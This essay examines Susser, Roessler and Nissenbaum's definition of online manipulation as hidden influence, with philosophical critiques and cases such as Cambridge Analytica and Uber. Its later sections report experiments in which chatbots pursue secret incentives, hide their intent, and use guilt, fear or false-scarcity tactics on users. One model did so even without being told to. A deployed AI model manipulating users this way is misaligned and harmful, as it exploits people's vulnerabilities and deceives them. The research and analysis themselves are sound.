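# "Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World" by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum

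## What is the article, and what do its authors mean by manipulation?

*Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), is an article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* about what it means to manipulate a person and why data-driven technology might make manipulation easier. The three philosophers take manipulation to be hidden influence. They dated the working paper 23 December 2018 and posted it online the following month.

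Legal and privacy scholars, among them Tal Zarsky, Ryan Calo and Karen Yeung, had already warned that companies could use what they know about people to steer them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum thought this work lacked a clear account of what manipulation is and how it differs from other kinds of influence. Calo, for instance, had described digital market manipulation as a dangerous form of persuasion, which leaves it unclear how something normally respectable turns bad. The authors therefore use "influence" as the neutral word for all the kinds and keep "persuasion" for the respectable one. They are concerned with influence on individuals, and with the manipulation of the media or of elections only so far as it works through individual decisions.

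*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, June 2019) is a shorter version of the article for policymakers. It refers readers to the longer article for the full defence, but critics have tended to quote the policy paper. The two define manipulation in slightly different words.

### Persuasion and coercion

On the authors' account there are two ways to change what someone decides: change the options, or change how the person understands them. Their running example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later on long summer days, so that working late would bring the team more commission. If that fails she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, although one is an argument and the other an incentive, because she acts openly and the staff can still decide that the money isn't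 worth it. If they do, she can threaten their jobs, or hold a gun to their heads. Now she is coercing them: she has left them only one acceptable option. (What counts as acceptable depends partly on circumstances. A salesman with another job offer can shrug off the threat of dismissal.)

Persuasion and coercion are close to opposites morally, but the authors stress that both leave the decision to the person being influenced. Someone coerced at gunpoint understands that compliance is the only acceptable course, and can explain afterwards exactly why she complied. Occasionally someone refuses, and the authors mention Germans who would not give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis even under threat of death. In the authors' words, a coerced person feels used, whereas a manipulated person feels played. The manipulator interferes with her decision-making itself, and she cannot quite say afterwards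 why she acted as she did or whose purposes she served.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum borrow a good deal from the philosopher Allen Wood, but they disagree with his view that manipulation subverts rational choice. They think what matters is whether the person is aware of the influence. In their view, openly swaying someone by irrational means isn't manipulation, and a person can be manipulated into a perfectly rational decision.

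### The martini cases

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum try to establish this with two stories about martinis, which challenge Robert Noggle's theory, the one they regard as the most systematic available. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) held that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals. Beliefs are ideally true, desires ideally aim at what the person has reason to want, and emotions ideally fit the situation. On this view, lying to people, tempting them and inciting them are all ways of moving psychological levers to the wrong setting.

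Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Your friends don't want to feel like drunks, so they parade the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. They have given you a desire for something you have reason to avoid, so on Noggle's theory they seem to be manipulators. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum disagree. They say that your friends coerced you if you could not resist, and persuaded you with bad reasons if you could. In both cases you knew what your friends were doing and could try to resist, and the choice was yours.

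Suppose other friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight. You are planning an evening of drinking, which you agree is a bad idea. They share articles on Facebook and Twitter about the calories in alcohol, expecting you to see them. You do, and you stay sober. By your own standards, your decision is closer to the ideal. The authors still call this manipulation, because your friends influenced your deliberation without your noticing and directed it to their own ends. They think the important difference from the earlier tempting, which was overt, is that this influence was hidden.

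This proves less if you reject either verdict, and the one about the posting is doubtful. The articles are presumably accurate and bear on something you care about. If anyone asked why you were drinking water, you would correctly mention the calories. You have missed only that your friends posted the articles with you in mind, which many people would call tact. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that you would feel manipulated if you found out, because someone else's reasons had moved you, but the reason that moved you was your own concern about your weight.

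### Deception and nudges

The authors treat deception as a form of manipulation that exploits one weakness, the lack of perfect information. If the manager threatens to fire people without having the authority to do it, or waves a convincing fake gun, her staff know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how. So an influence can be hidden even when the influencer is standing in front of you. Other forms of manipulation don't require falsehoods. A manipulator can frame accurate information misleadingly, or dwell on an irrelevant fact so that it gets undue weight. In an argument with your partner, you can casually mention something they still feel guilty about from last week. Advertisers pay celebrities to appear with a product.

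This brings manipulation close to nudging. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "nudge" for a change to the context in which someone decides (the "choice architecture") that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much. Many nudges work through the same biases that manipulators use. The authors consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. Nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because people know what the labels are for and the labels help them think. Minnesota truthfully told its citizens that 90 per cent of them pay their taxes, hoping that the rest would follow. The authors call this "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state conveyed it, because the purpose may have been hidden.

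"Online Manipulation" uses a cafeteria that puts certain foods at eye level as an example of a nudge that treats everyone alike. The authors say that most of what Thaler and Sunstein recommend is transparent and corrects biases. In the policy paper, Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, though they add that it may still be justified.

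Sunstein doubts that anyone can spell out "hidden" well enough to define manipulation by it. He instead defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues say that a government that orders graphic health warnings on cigarette packs need not explain the psychology that makes them work for their influence to count as open. Nobody knows everything that shapes a decision, and people get by on reliable assumptions. The average person assumes, rightly, that health officials want to discourage smoking and are using some information and some disgust to do it. Suppose instead that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put the warnings there, so as to drive people from smoking to drinking. The packet would look the same, but the influence would be hidden because the assumption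 would be false.

That seems a good reply. It suggests that the influencer's identity, aim and general method have to be open. The authors also have their own objection to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition. Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation of a kidnapper could be justified. But if it is, then presumably it engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as it should have, and it is hard to see why his definition still classes it as manipulation.

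### The definition

"Online Manipulation" defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The influence may be on beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour. It is hidden if the target isn't conscious of it, or can't become conscious of it because it undermines assumptions that usually hold. People expect much of what shapes their experience to lie outside their awareness, for example, but they don't expect to be living on a set, as in *The Truman Show*. The paper adds that the hiding must be intentional, which raises the question of whether automated systems can manipulate people.

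Apart from intent, hiddenness is the only necessary condition for manipulation. Exploiting vulnerabilities is how people impose hidden influences, though this is slightly at odds with the rule for nudges, where it seemed to be a second condition. Targeting, or fitting an influence to a particular person's vulnerabilities, makes manipulation worse because it makes the influence more effective, but an untargeted hidden influence is still manipulation.

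In the policy paper, Susser and colleagues make both part of the definition: to manipulate is to influence someone's decision-making intentionally and covertly "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Read literally, this excludes a covert message broadcast identically to millions, which the article's definition covers. It may also exclude the friends with their calorie articles, since they exploited no obvious weakness. The policy paper's notion of covertness is narrower too, because the target must be both unaware of the influence and unable to become aware of it easily, while the article requires only one of these. These differences may arise only because the policy paper states the account more briefly. Susser and colleagues also suggest there that manipulation comes in degrees.

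Manipulation is a "success concept", a term the authors take from Wood, because an attempt counts as manipulation only if it affects the target's decision. Deception is similar, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. Showing that manipulation occurred therefore requires evidence of both the influencer's intent and the effect on the target, and evidence of the effect may be impossible to get. So the authors turn to *manipulative practices*, "strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation". Such practices are hidden, exploit vulnerabilities and are targeted. Paul Ohm (2019), in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, picked out this definition as one that Congress could use.

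### Does it have to be hidden?

Ohm also conceded that people may feel manipulated by someone acting openly, and philosophers have described such cases. In Anne Barnhill's example, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to travel to New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty, as he intends, and cancels. In Moti Gorin's example, Adams and Wilson are rivals for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness. He doesn't hide his aim, and eventually she relapses.

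The authors treat these cases like the parade of martinis. Janice and Wilson knew what was going on, so they were coerced if they could not resist, and otherwise they simply acted on bad reasons.

This dilemma doesn't hold up well. One part of it is the claim that an irresistible temptation is coercion. On the authors' own account, coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim complies because she can see that. Adams removes none of Wilson's options. Staying sober is still open to her, and she knows it is the better choice. If she drinks because she can't help it, she has not judged drinking to be the only acceptable thing to do. If "coercion" covers anything that overpowers a person, then coercion no longer leaves decision-making intact, which was what separated it from manipulation.

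"Moved by bad reasons" is no better as a description of someone who gives in when she could have held out, because she may still think the reasons are bad as she walks to the bar. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Susser and colleagues discuss it, and take the drinker's inner struggle as the clearest sign that the choice was hers. By contrast, Noggle now holds, in *Manipulation* (2025), that manipulators work by inducing mistakes, and that an akratic choice is a mistake just as a false belief is. On his view, pressure such as nagging or emotional blackmail is manipulative when it works through akrasia. If he is right, Adams manipulated Wilson openly, rather than coercing or persuading her.

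It is not settled whether Noggle's claim about akrasia is right. In the March 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he leaves open whether it will convince people. The claim also fits Wilson's case better than Janice's. Janice may simply conclude that her parents' fear matters more than a holiday. If so, the authors seem about right that she acted on reasons, good or bad.

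In the policy paper, Susser and colleagues try another answer. They suspect that an overt guilt trip is usually a failed covert one, and they say the attempt at covertness is central. On this view, someone who habitually makes such attempts is manipulative, but strictly speaking has not manipulated anyone who saw through them. Some guilt trips may be failed covert ones, but Adams hides nothing. Everyone involved also knows what is wanted in two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a teenager nags for a new phone and adolescents press a friend to smoke.

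Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could defend their definition by saying that they are only reserving the word "manipulation" for one kind of influence. Ohm reads them this way, with the restriction to hidden action clarifying the discussion even if it departs from how people talk. That defence is sensible, but the authors make the stronger claim that the overt cases are not manipulation and that their definition captures what is essential to it.

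### Klenk's objection

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, raises an objection in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by telling him to imagine what his colleagues will think, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation is hidden influence, no manipulation took place. Klenk thinks this is wrong for several reasons. Whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how sharp or lucky the other person is. If people can prevent manipulation by spotting it, perhaps they ought to, and then those who fail are partly at fault. Politicians will also find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the perpetrators.

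The obvious fix is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk says the authors reject this, citing their remark that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target is unaware. But that remark is about success, and it comes just after they call attempted covertness central. He quotes them only from the policy paper, which doesn't define manipulative practices. The definition in the article answers much of the objection.

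If you see through a lie, the liar has not deceived you, but he has still lied, and nobody thinks the worse of people who believed him. In the same way, the salesman has engaged in a manipulative practice if a reasonable person would expect his patter to work covertly on buyers, whatever this buyer noticed. The blame stays with the salesman, as Klenk wants. Klenk does consider separating manipulative action from being manipulated, but says that defenders of hiddenness cannot do this, because theirs is a theory of manipulative action. "Online Manipulation" offers a theory of both.

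This answer leaves two problems, though. The authors define manipulative practices by the manipulation one should expect from them, so a strategy that hides nothing can't be one, and Adams still doesn't count as manipulative. The problem about discovery also returns when many people discover the influence. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn thirty and begins to see advertisements for baby products. She had no plans for children and knows why she is seeing the advertisements, but they make her waver anyway. As long as few people know what Zaire knows, the authors can say that the advertiser uses a manipulative practice, even if it does not strictly manipulate her. Once nearly everyone knows, a reasonable person would no longer expect the influence to stay hidden, so the practice stops being manipulative although neither it nor its effects have changed.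 The authors could answer that this is unlikely to happen soon. In the policy paper they say that understanding manipulation means knowing who is doing it, by what strategy and why, and few people know that much about the advertisements they see.

### Careless influence

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if he tries to get someone to do, think or feel something and does not care whether his method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do so. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users push messages. The messages are manipulative if the designers chose them to keep people using the app and would have done so whatever the messages revealed, but not if the designers chose them because they show people a reason to be mindful. Klenk has since replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because, as he explains in *Rethinking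 Manipulation* (2024), "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

This account seems to reverse both of the authors' verdicts on the martini cases. The friends who parade the drinks manipulate you because they are using whatever works, while the friends who post about calories don't, because they have apparently picked something that shows you a reason you really have. Noggle's 1996 theory supports the same conclusions. The martini cases are therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already lean towards the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

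The drawback of Klenk's account is its breadth. It counts shops as manipulators when they don't care whether customers see their reasons for buying, which they rarely do, and parents of small children when they just do what works, which is often. It even counts a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments happen to win votes. Klenk accepts these results by treating manipulation as a morally neutral term, and allows that coercion may be a form of it. He has since named over-breadth as a key challenge for the view. Susser and colleagues' definition is better on this point because, whatever it leaves out, it distinguishes manipulation from coercion and from ordinary selling.

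Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also argues that hiddenness covers both too much and too little. Klenk says it covers too much because many ordinary decisions arise from mental processes that nobody notices, and these are often not manipulative. This objection does not apply to the authors' definition, which counts only influences that somebody intends to hide. The objection that hiddenness covers too little is more serious. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, a trick that buyers may recognise and still fall for. Another example is the "roach motel", a service that users find exhausting to cancel. It is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices that serve the service and may harm them, and its victims often know perfectly well what is happening. The authors would not dispute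 these facts. In the policy paper they say that some dark patterns overtly inconvenience people and so fall short of manipulation. Counting the roach motel as manipulation would require a different definition.

### Definitions since 2025

Recent philosophers have mostly not defined manipulation as covert influence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle says that the covert-influence view compellingly explains why manipulation is hostile to reason and works well for framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting, but he thinks that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure count against it. Among the newer rivals he describes, Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons by exploiting their capacity to reason rather than bypassing it. Sunstein (2025) doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition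 and thinks an approximate one is enough for the law. Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists. He lists features that make an influence more or less like the clear cases, including a lack of transparency and the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities. Cohen's view is probably the closest of these to that of Susser and colleagues, since his list includes two of their three marks of a manipulative practice, though he treats neither as essential.

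Researchers who study software also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) flatly denies that it must. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which covers conversations with language models, adapts its criteria from Susser and colleagues and looks for a covert objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites Klenk as well as Susser and colleagues, but defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. A chatbot that openly shames a user into staying online could count as manipulative under that definition, but not under one that requires covertness, unless the chatbot also hid its aim.

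## Why would digital technology make manipulation easier, and has it?

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decision-making. That definition doesn't imply that the technology makes manipulation easier. "Online Manipulation" argues for this separately and concludes that people have become "more manipulable, and—there is reason to believe—more manipulated". It gives three reasons, under the headings of surveillance, digital platforms and mediation.

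### Three mechanisms

A manipulator has to know a person's weaknesses, and finding them used to take effort. Now people reveal a lot about themselves, deliberately when they post photographs and unwittingly when a website records how long they stay and which advertisements they click on. Staying offline offers little protection, because card purchases leave records, police cameras read number plates and employers monitor their staff. Calo also describes "disclosure ratcheting", in which a company nudges people into revealing more than they meant to and uses what it learns to design better nudges.

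Being discreet doesn't help much either, because companies can infer a person's weaknesses from other people's data. "Online Manipulation" cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who showed that a model could infer a good deal about a person's politics, sexual orientation and personality from their Facebook "likes". Anyone with such a model can apply it to people who never took a personality test. Yeung points out that platforms also adjust what each user sees based on patterns across the whole population. A company may therefore know about a weakness that the person is unaware of.

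Platforms make this knowledge easy to use. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) adapts the familiar cafeteria example, imagining one that rearranges its food for every person who walks in. That would be hard to do with real food, but websites and apps do something similar all the time. Yeung calls the result a "hypernudge", a nudge that is driven by large-scale data and continually adjusted to the individual. Calo uses the term "digital market manipulation" for companies' use of such data to exploit consumers' biases, which he warns will let them "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born".

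Susser gives an example from Marijn Sax and colleagues. When the fitness app Garmin Connect detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which is a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

The third mechanism, mediation, comes from the philosophy of technology. People who wear glasses look through them without noticing them until they get dirty or break. People stop noticing their phones and computers in a similar way, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that influence exerted through these devices is already partly hidden. The reach of that influence is also practically unlimited, because people use the devices for so much.

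The point about reach is sound, but the point about attention seems the weakest part of the argument. Someone who stops noticing her phone while using it still sees what it shows her, including the advertisements, and readers stop noticing paper too. More plausibly, people rarely think about how an app chose what to show them, or when, and so miss influence that works through selection and timing. Designers may also make devices unobtrusive simply because people like them that way, so this need not be the intentional hiding that the paper's definition of manipulation requires.

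### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

"Online Manipulation" applies its account to three cases. One concerns a leaked Facebook document, reported on by an Australian newspaper in May 2017, about identifying when users as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook replied that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that it did not use the analysis to target advertisements. Although it is unclear whether Facebook did this, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say the practice described in the document would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", because it exploits a vulnerability, targets individuals and leaves them unaware of why they are seeing that advertisement at that moment.

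In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. An insider's account makes the charge more credible than it was in 2019, when the paper was published, but it is still disputed.

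Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data from a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but the quiz app also collected data about their friends, so as many as 87 million accounts may have been affected. A co-founder turned whistleblower said that the company had used the data to target people's "inner demons". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum conclude that the company engaged in manipulative practices, because voters would not have known that the messages were tailored to them, or how.

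Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are less consistent about whether Cambridge Analytica's efforts worked. They call how effective the efforts were a mystery, but also say it "seems incontrovertible" that they worked at some level. Later findings give reason for more doubt. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner reported that the company had mostly used standard methods and widely available technology. Her investigators thought its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build its models, and found that some people inside the company also doubted the predictions' accuracy.

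The quality of the profiles matters to the judgment of manipulation as well as to the history, because whether a practice is manipulative depends on what a reasonable person should expect from it. If the profiles were poor, someone who knew this might have expected the practice to waste money rather than manipulate anyone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that the company was at least trying to manipulate people, but their definition of a manipulative practice doesn't mention trying.

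Uber is the most useful case because "Online Manipulation" assesses its practices separately. Uber's drivers are free to log off, so the company needs ways to keep them on the road and send them where it wants. Until October 2015, its maps showed drivers the exact extra fare in each busy area. According to Calo and Alex Rosenblat, the maps then kept the colours but dropped the prices, and mixed current demand with predicted demand. "Online Manipulation" treats these later maps as clearly manipulative because they mislead drivers about what they will earn.

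By contrast, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't think it obviously manipulative for Uber's app to line up the next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening, even if they may feel pressured. They also don't consider it manipulative for the app to tell drivers who try to log off that they are, say, $10 short of making $330. These messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals, but they are neither hidden nor much targeted. But they would be manipulative if Uber secretly timed them to a driver's unpaid bills.

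That last comparison shows that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think the reason for a message's timing has to be in the open, as well as the message itself. The driver would see much the same message either way, but in the second case he would not know that Uber had chosen the moment because he was desperate. They also describe, but never judge, Uber staff adopting female personas in messages because the mostly male drivers were more likely to respond to them. This looks like a clear case of manipulation on their account, since it deceives drivers about who is writing to them.

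### Are people more manipulable?

"Online Manipulation" cites, as early experimental evidence, a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who ran advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached over 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to a user's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These are relative gains, and few people who see an advertisement buy anything. The influence was partly hidden, since users knew they were looking at advertisements but not that someone had matched the wording to their personality.

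Later results on personalisation are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which GPT-4 tailored messages to as many as nine personal attributes, but the messages did no better on average than a good generic one. In another, a language model was significantly better at changing people's positions when it had basic information about them.

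The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and compared their opinions before and after. Giving the models personal information about the participants increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 percentage points on average. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence increased it much more, to 10.6 points from the 8.3 produced by a simple instruction to be persuasive.

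Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether people noticed what was moving them. Their results still count against the idea that personal data is what makes digital influence powerful. However, the personal data they used covered only people's demographics, politics and existing views on the issue. Susser and colleagues worry about a different sort of knowledge, such as knowing that someone feels worthless tonight. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made the models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. To the extent that false claims persuaded people, those people were deceived, which Susser and colleagues count as manipulation even without tailoring.

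*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies something closer to hidden influence. In two experiments, 2,012 people who regularly read e-books used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The results were as follows.

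| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, without labels, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.)

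The experiment gives strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people without their noticing, but its results fit less well with the idea that such influence works because it is hidden. Concealment reduced the chatbot's success by a third, apparently because the chatbot gave up some effective techniques, such as describing the rival books flatly. Labels and a warning told people what was being promoted, but made no statistically significant difference to what they chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. If so, the influence was still partly hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, because people knew its aim but didn't recognise its method.

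The stakes were low, since nobody was spending their own money. When the researchers revealed everything afterwards, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, a milder reaction than one would expect from people who felt manipulated.

None of these studies compares people today with people before the internet, so none directly shows that people have become more manipulable. Salvi and colleagues also didn't include a human bookseller with the same instructions, who might have done just as well. But a bookseller can talk to only a few customers at once, whereas companies can now give millions of people a skilled salesman each, with or without much data about each person. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's point about reach therefore looks better supported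 than their point about surveillance.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

*The Hidden Puppet Master* turns Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's three marks of a manipulative practice into experimental conditions, using a framework called PUPPET. The researchers asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to seek advice from GPT-4o on an everyday question, such as what to do about loneliness or whether to start investing. To hide the influence, they gave the model an incentive and told it to keep that incentive secret. Some incentives were harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot, while others were prosocial, meant to serve people's wellbeing.

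The researchers offered the model three tactics for exploiting vulnerabilities at each turn, drawn from emotional appeals such as guilt, tricks of attention such as false scarcity, and social pressure. The model could use one or none. Some versions also had the user's personality scores, moral values and personal details to use for targeting. Two control versions gave balanced advice.

Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A harmful hidden incentive roughly doubled the odds that they would move towards the harmful belief (an odds ratio of 2.01). The study also reports an average change of 15.7 points, but this counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

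The study supports the worry about hidden aims, but it can't show that hiding them caused the effect, because the manipulative versions had both a secret incentive and a set of tactics, and the controls had neither. The study had no chatbot that pushed just as hard for the same conclusion while admitting that it was doing so.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. All 488 participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive. For about half of them, the interface began after the third reply to flag manipulative tactics, explain how they might work on the reader and name the incentive behind them. On average, participants moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without these warnings and 3.3 points with them, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.50).

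This is the best evidence here that hiddenness matters. It also suggests that the "Sponsored" labels did so little because they disclosed only an aim, while this interface disclosed the method as well. That fits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's reply to Sunstein about cigarette warnings. But the interface also described the tactics as manipulative and explained the harm they might do, and such openly hostile commentary might weaken the effect of honest advice too.

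It also took its information about the chatbot's tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which ordinary users would not have. When Smith and colleagues had another model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers barely matched those of human readers. Another problem for automated detection is that the language of a conversation may be a poor guide to its effect. In the PUPPET data, nearly all the existing measures of manipulative language were unrelated to how much people changed their minds. This gives some support to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's distinction between manipulative practices and successful manipulation, but it also makes it harder to say which practices a reasonable person should expect to succeed.

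### Manipulation that nobody planned

In all these chatbot experiments, the researchers intended the influence, since they wrote the goal into the instructions, but they did not always choose the means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as getting someone to support a policy, and in some conditions also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, it used at least one such tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to. Without that instruction it still did so in 8.8 per cent, and some of those replies appealed to fear or guilt.

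Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition can probably handle this, since whoever sets a covert goal intends a covert influence, even if the system finds its own way of exerting it. Cases in which nobody sets a covert goal are harder. Suppose engineers train a recommender system to maximise the time people spend on an app and, without anyone at the company knowing, it learns to show unhappy teenagers posts that make them feel worse, because they then stay longer. Chatbots could develop in a similar way. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can reward flattery, so that manipulation emerges without malicious instruction.

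"Online Manipulation" defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence, so the recommender does not manipulate anyone, because nobody intended to hide anything. The company perhaps should have expected the recommender's effect, but that does not make the recommender a manipulative practice. Whether a practice is manipulative depends on whether a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, which already requires intentional hiding. If the company finds out about the effect and leaves the system running, the case against it is stronger, though knowing about a hidden effect is still not quite the same as intending it.

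*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, proposes dropping intention and asking instead whether an influence is accidental. YouTube's recommendations keep people watching because the system optimises for that, so their influence isn't accidental, even if nobody planned any particular instance of it. This can't be a complete account of manipulation, since recommending good cooking videos to a keen cook isn't accidental either. The post accepts the need to separate manipulative influences from the rest.

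Susser and colleagues could do that by still requiring the influence to be hidden, but allowing the hiding to be either intended or a result of what the system optimises for. That would cover a recommender whose training favoured a tactic because it worked better when people didn't notice it. It would not cover every system that exploits people. The bookshop experiment suggests that optimising for sales need not favour concealment, since the chatbots sold more when they weren't trying to hide.

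Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intent because people don't expect others to meddle with their decisions, and that reason seems to support this change. The teenagers in the example don't expect a system to have learned, by trial and error on millions of users, that making them unhappy keeps them online. Hearing that no one had intended this would probably not reassure them. The company would still have chosen what the system optimised for, and could be held responsible for that choice even if it hadn't planned the tactic.

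## What harm does manipulation do?

The obvious answer is that manipulation leaves people worse off. A company that advertises to teenagers when they feel worthless presumably hopes they will buy something they don't need, or pay too much. Calo takes this view. He thinks online influence becomes worrying when the company's interests diverge from the customer's.

Susser and colleagues list exploitation, impoverishment and unfairness among the harms that manipulation can cause, but they treat these as secondary for two reasons. Manipulation can be good for its target, as when your friends' posts about calories keep you sober. And even when the target loses money, they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can recognise and endorse.

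If you agree that the friends manipulated you, the first reason shows that lost welfare can't be the whole explanation. The second reason is really the conclusion that Susser and colleagues want to reach. In the policy paper, they argue for it by calling the welfare harm "derivative": people who run their own lives usually protect their own interests, so people who lose that ability usually end up worse off, and a policy that protected only their money would leave the cause in place. This may be right about causes, but a cause need not matter more than its effect. A loose stair carpet, for example, matters because it can cause a broken hip. If autonomy deserves first place, it must be important apart from the losses that follow when people lack it.

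### What autonomy requires

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum divide autonomy into two conditions, as philosophers often do. *Competency* means having the mental, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. *Authenticity* means being able to reflect critically on one's values, desires and goals and endorse them as one's own. Someone who grew up in a cult might reason well and still lack authenticity, because she can't question what the cult taught her.

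Susser and colleagues recognize that people decide partly on emotion and learn to deliberate from others, who also supply many of their options. They don't require people to be perfectly rational or to reflect on every step. A person only has to be able, if asked about an action, to give a rough account of her reasons and stand by them. Susser and colleagues leave open whether delusional reasons would be enough.

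Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use native advertising, which mimics the articles or posts around it, to show how hidden influence damages both competency and authenticity. Someone reading the news judges each item as news, and recognising one as a sales pitch takes special vigilance. She may therefore mistake the ad for news as she deliberates, which damages her competency. The authors say she also can't endorse the resulting decision as her own, which damages its authenticity.

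The point about competency is convincing, but the one about authenticity is less so. Suppose she buys running shoes after reading such a piece, learns that it was an advertisement, and still likes the shoes for the reasons it gave. She can explain her choice and stand by it, so it passes the authors' test. Most people in the bookshop experiment likewise still wanted their book after learning how the chatbot had steered them. The authors could also require her to endorse how she came by her reasons, and they do say that autonomous people can endorse "the terms of their decisions". But few people know how they came by most of their reasons, and the authors wanted a test that ordinary people could pass.

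### Whose weaknesses?

The article is mainly about vulnerabilities that depend on circumstances, rather than those everyone shares because they have a body. *Structural* vulnerabilities come from belonging to a group, such as people who are poor or who face discrimination over their gender or sexuality. *Individual* vulnerabilities come from a person's own history, personality or habits. For example, someone who knows less about technology may be easier to manipulate online than another person in a similar social position.

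These vulnerabilities can compound. Susser and colleagues point out that many communities of colour in America live under closer surveillance than white communities. Closer surveillance produces more information about people's individual weaknesses, which a manipulator can use.

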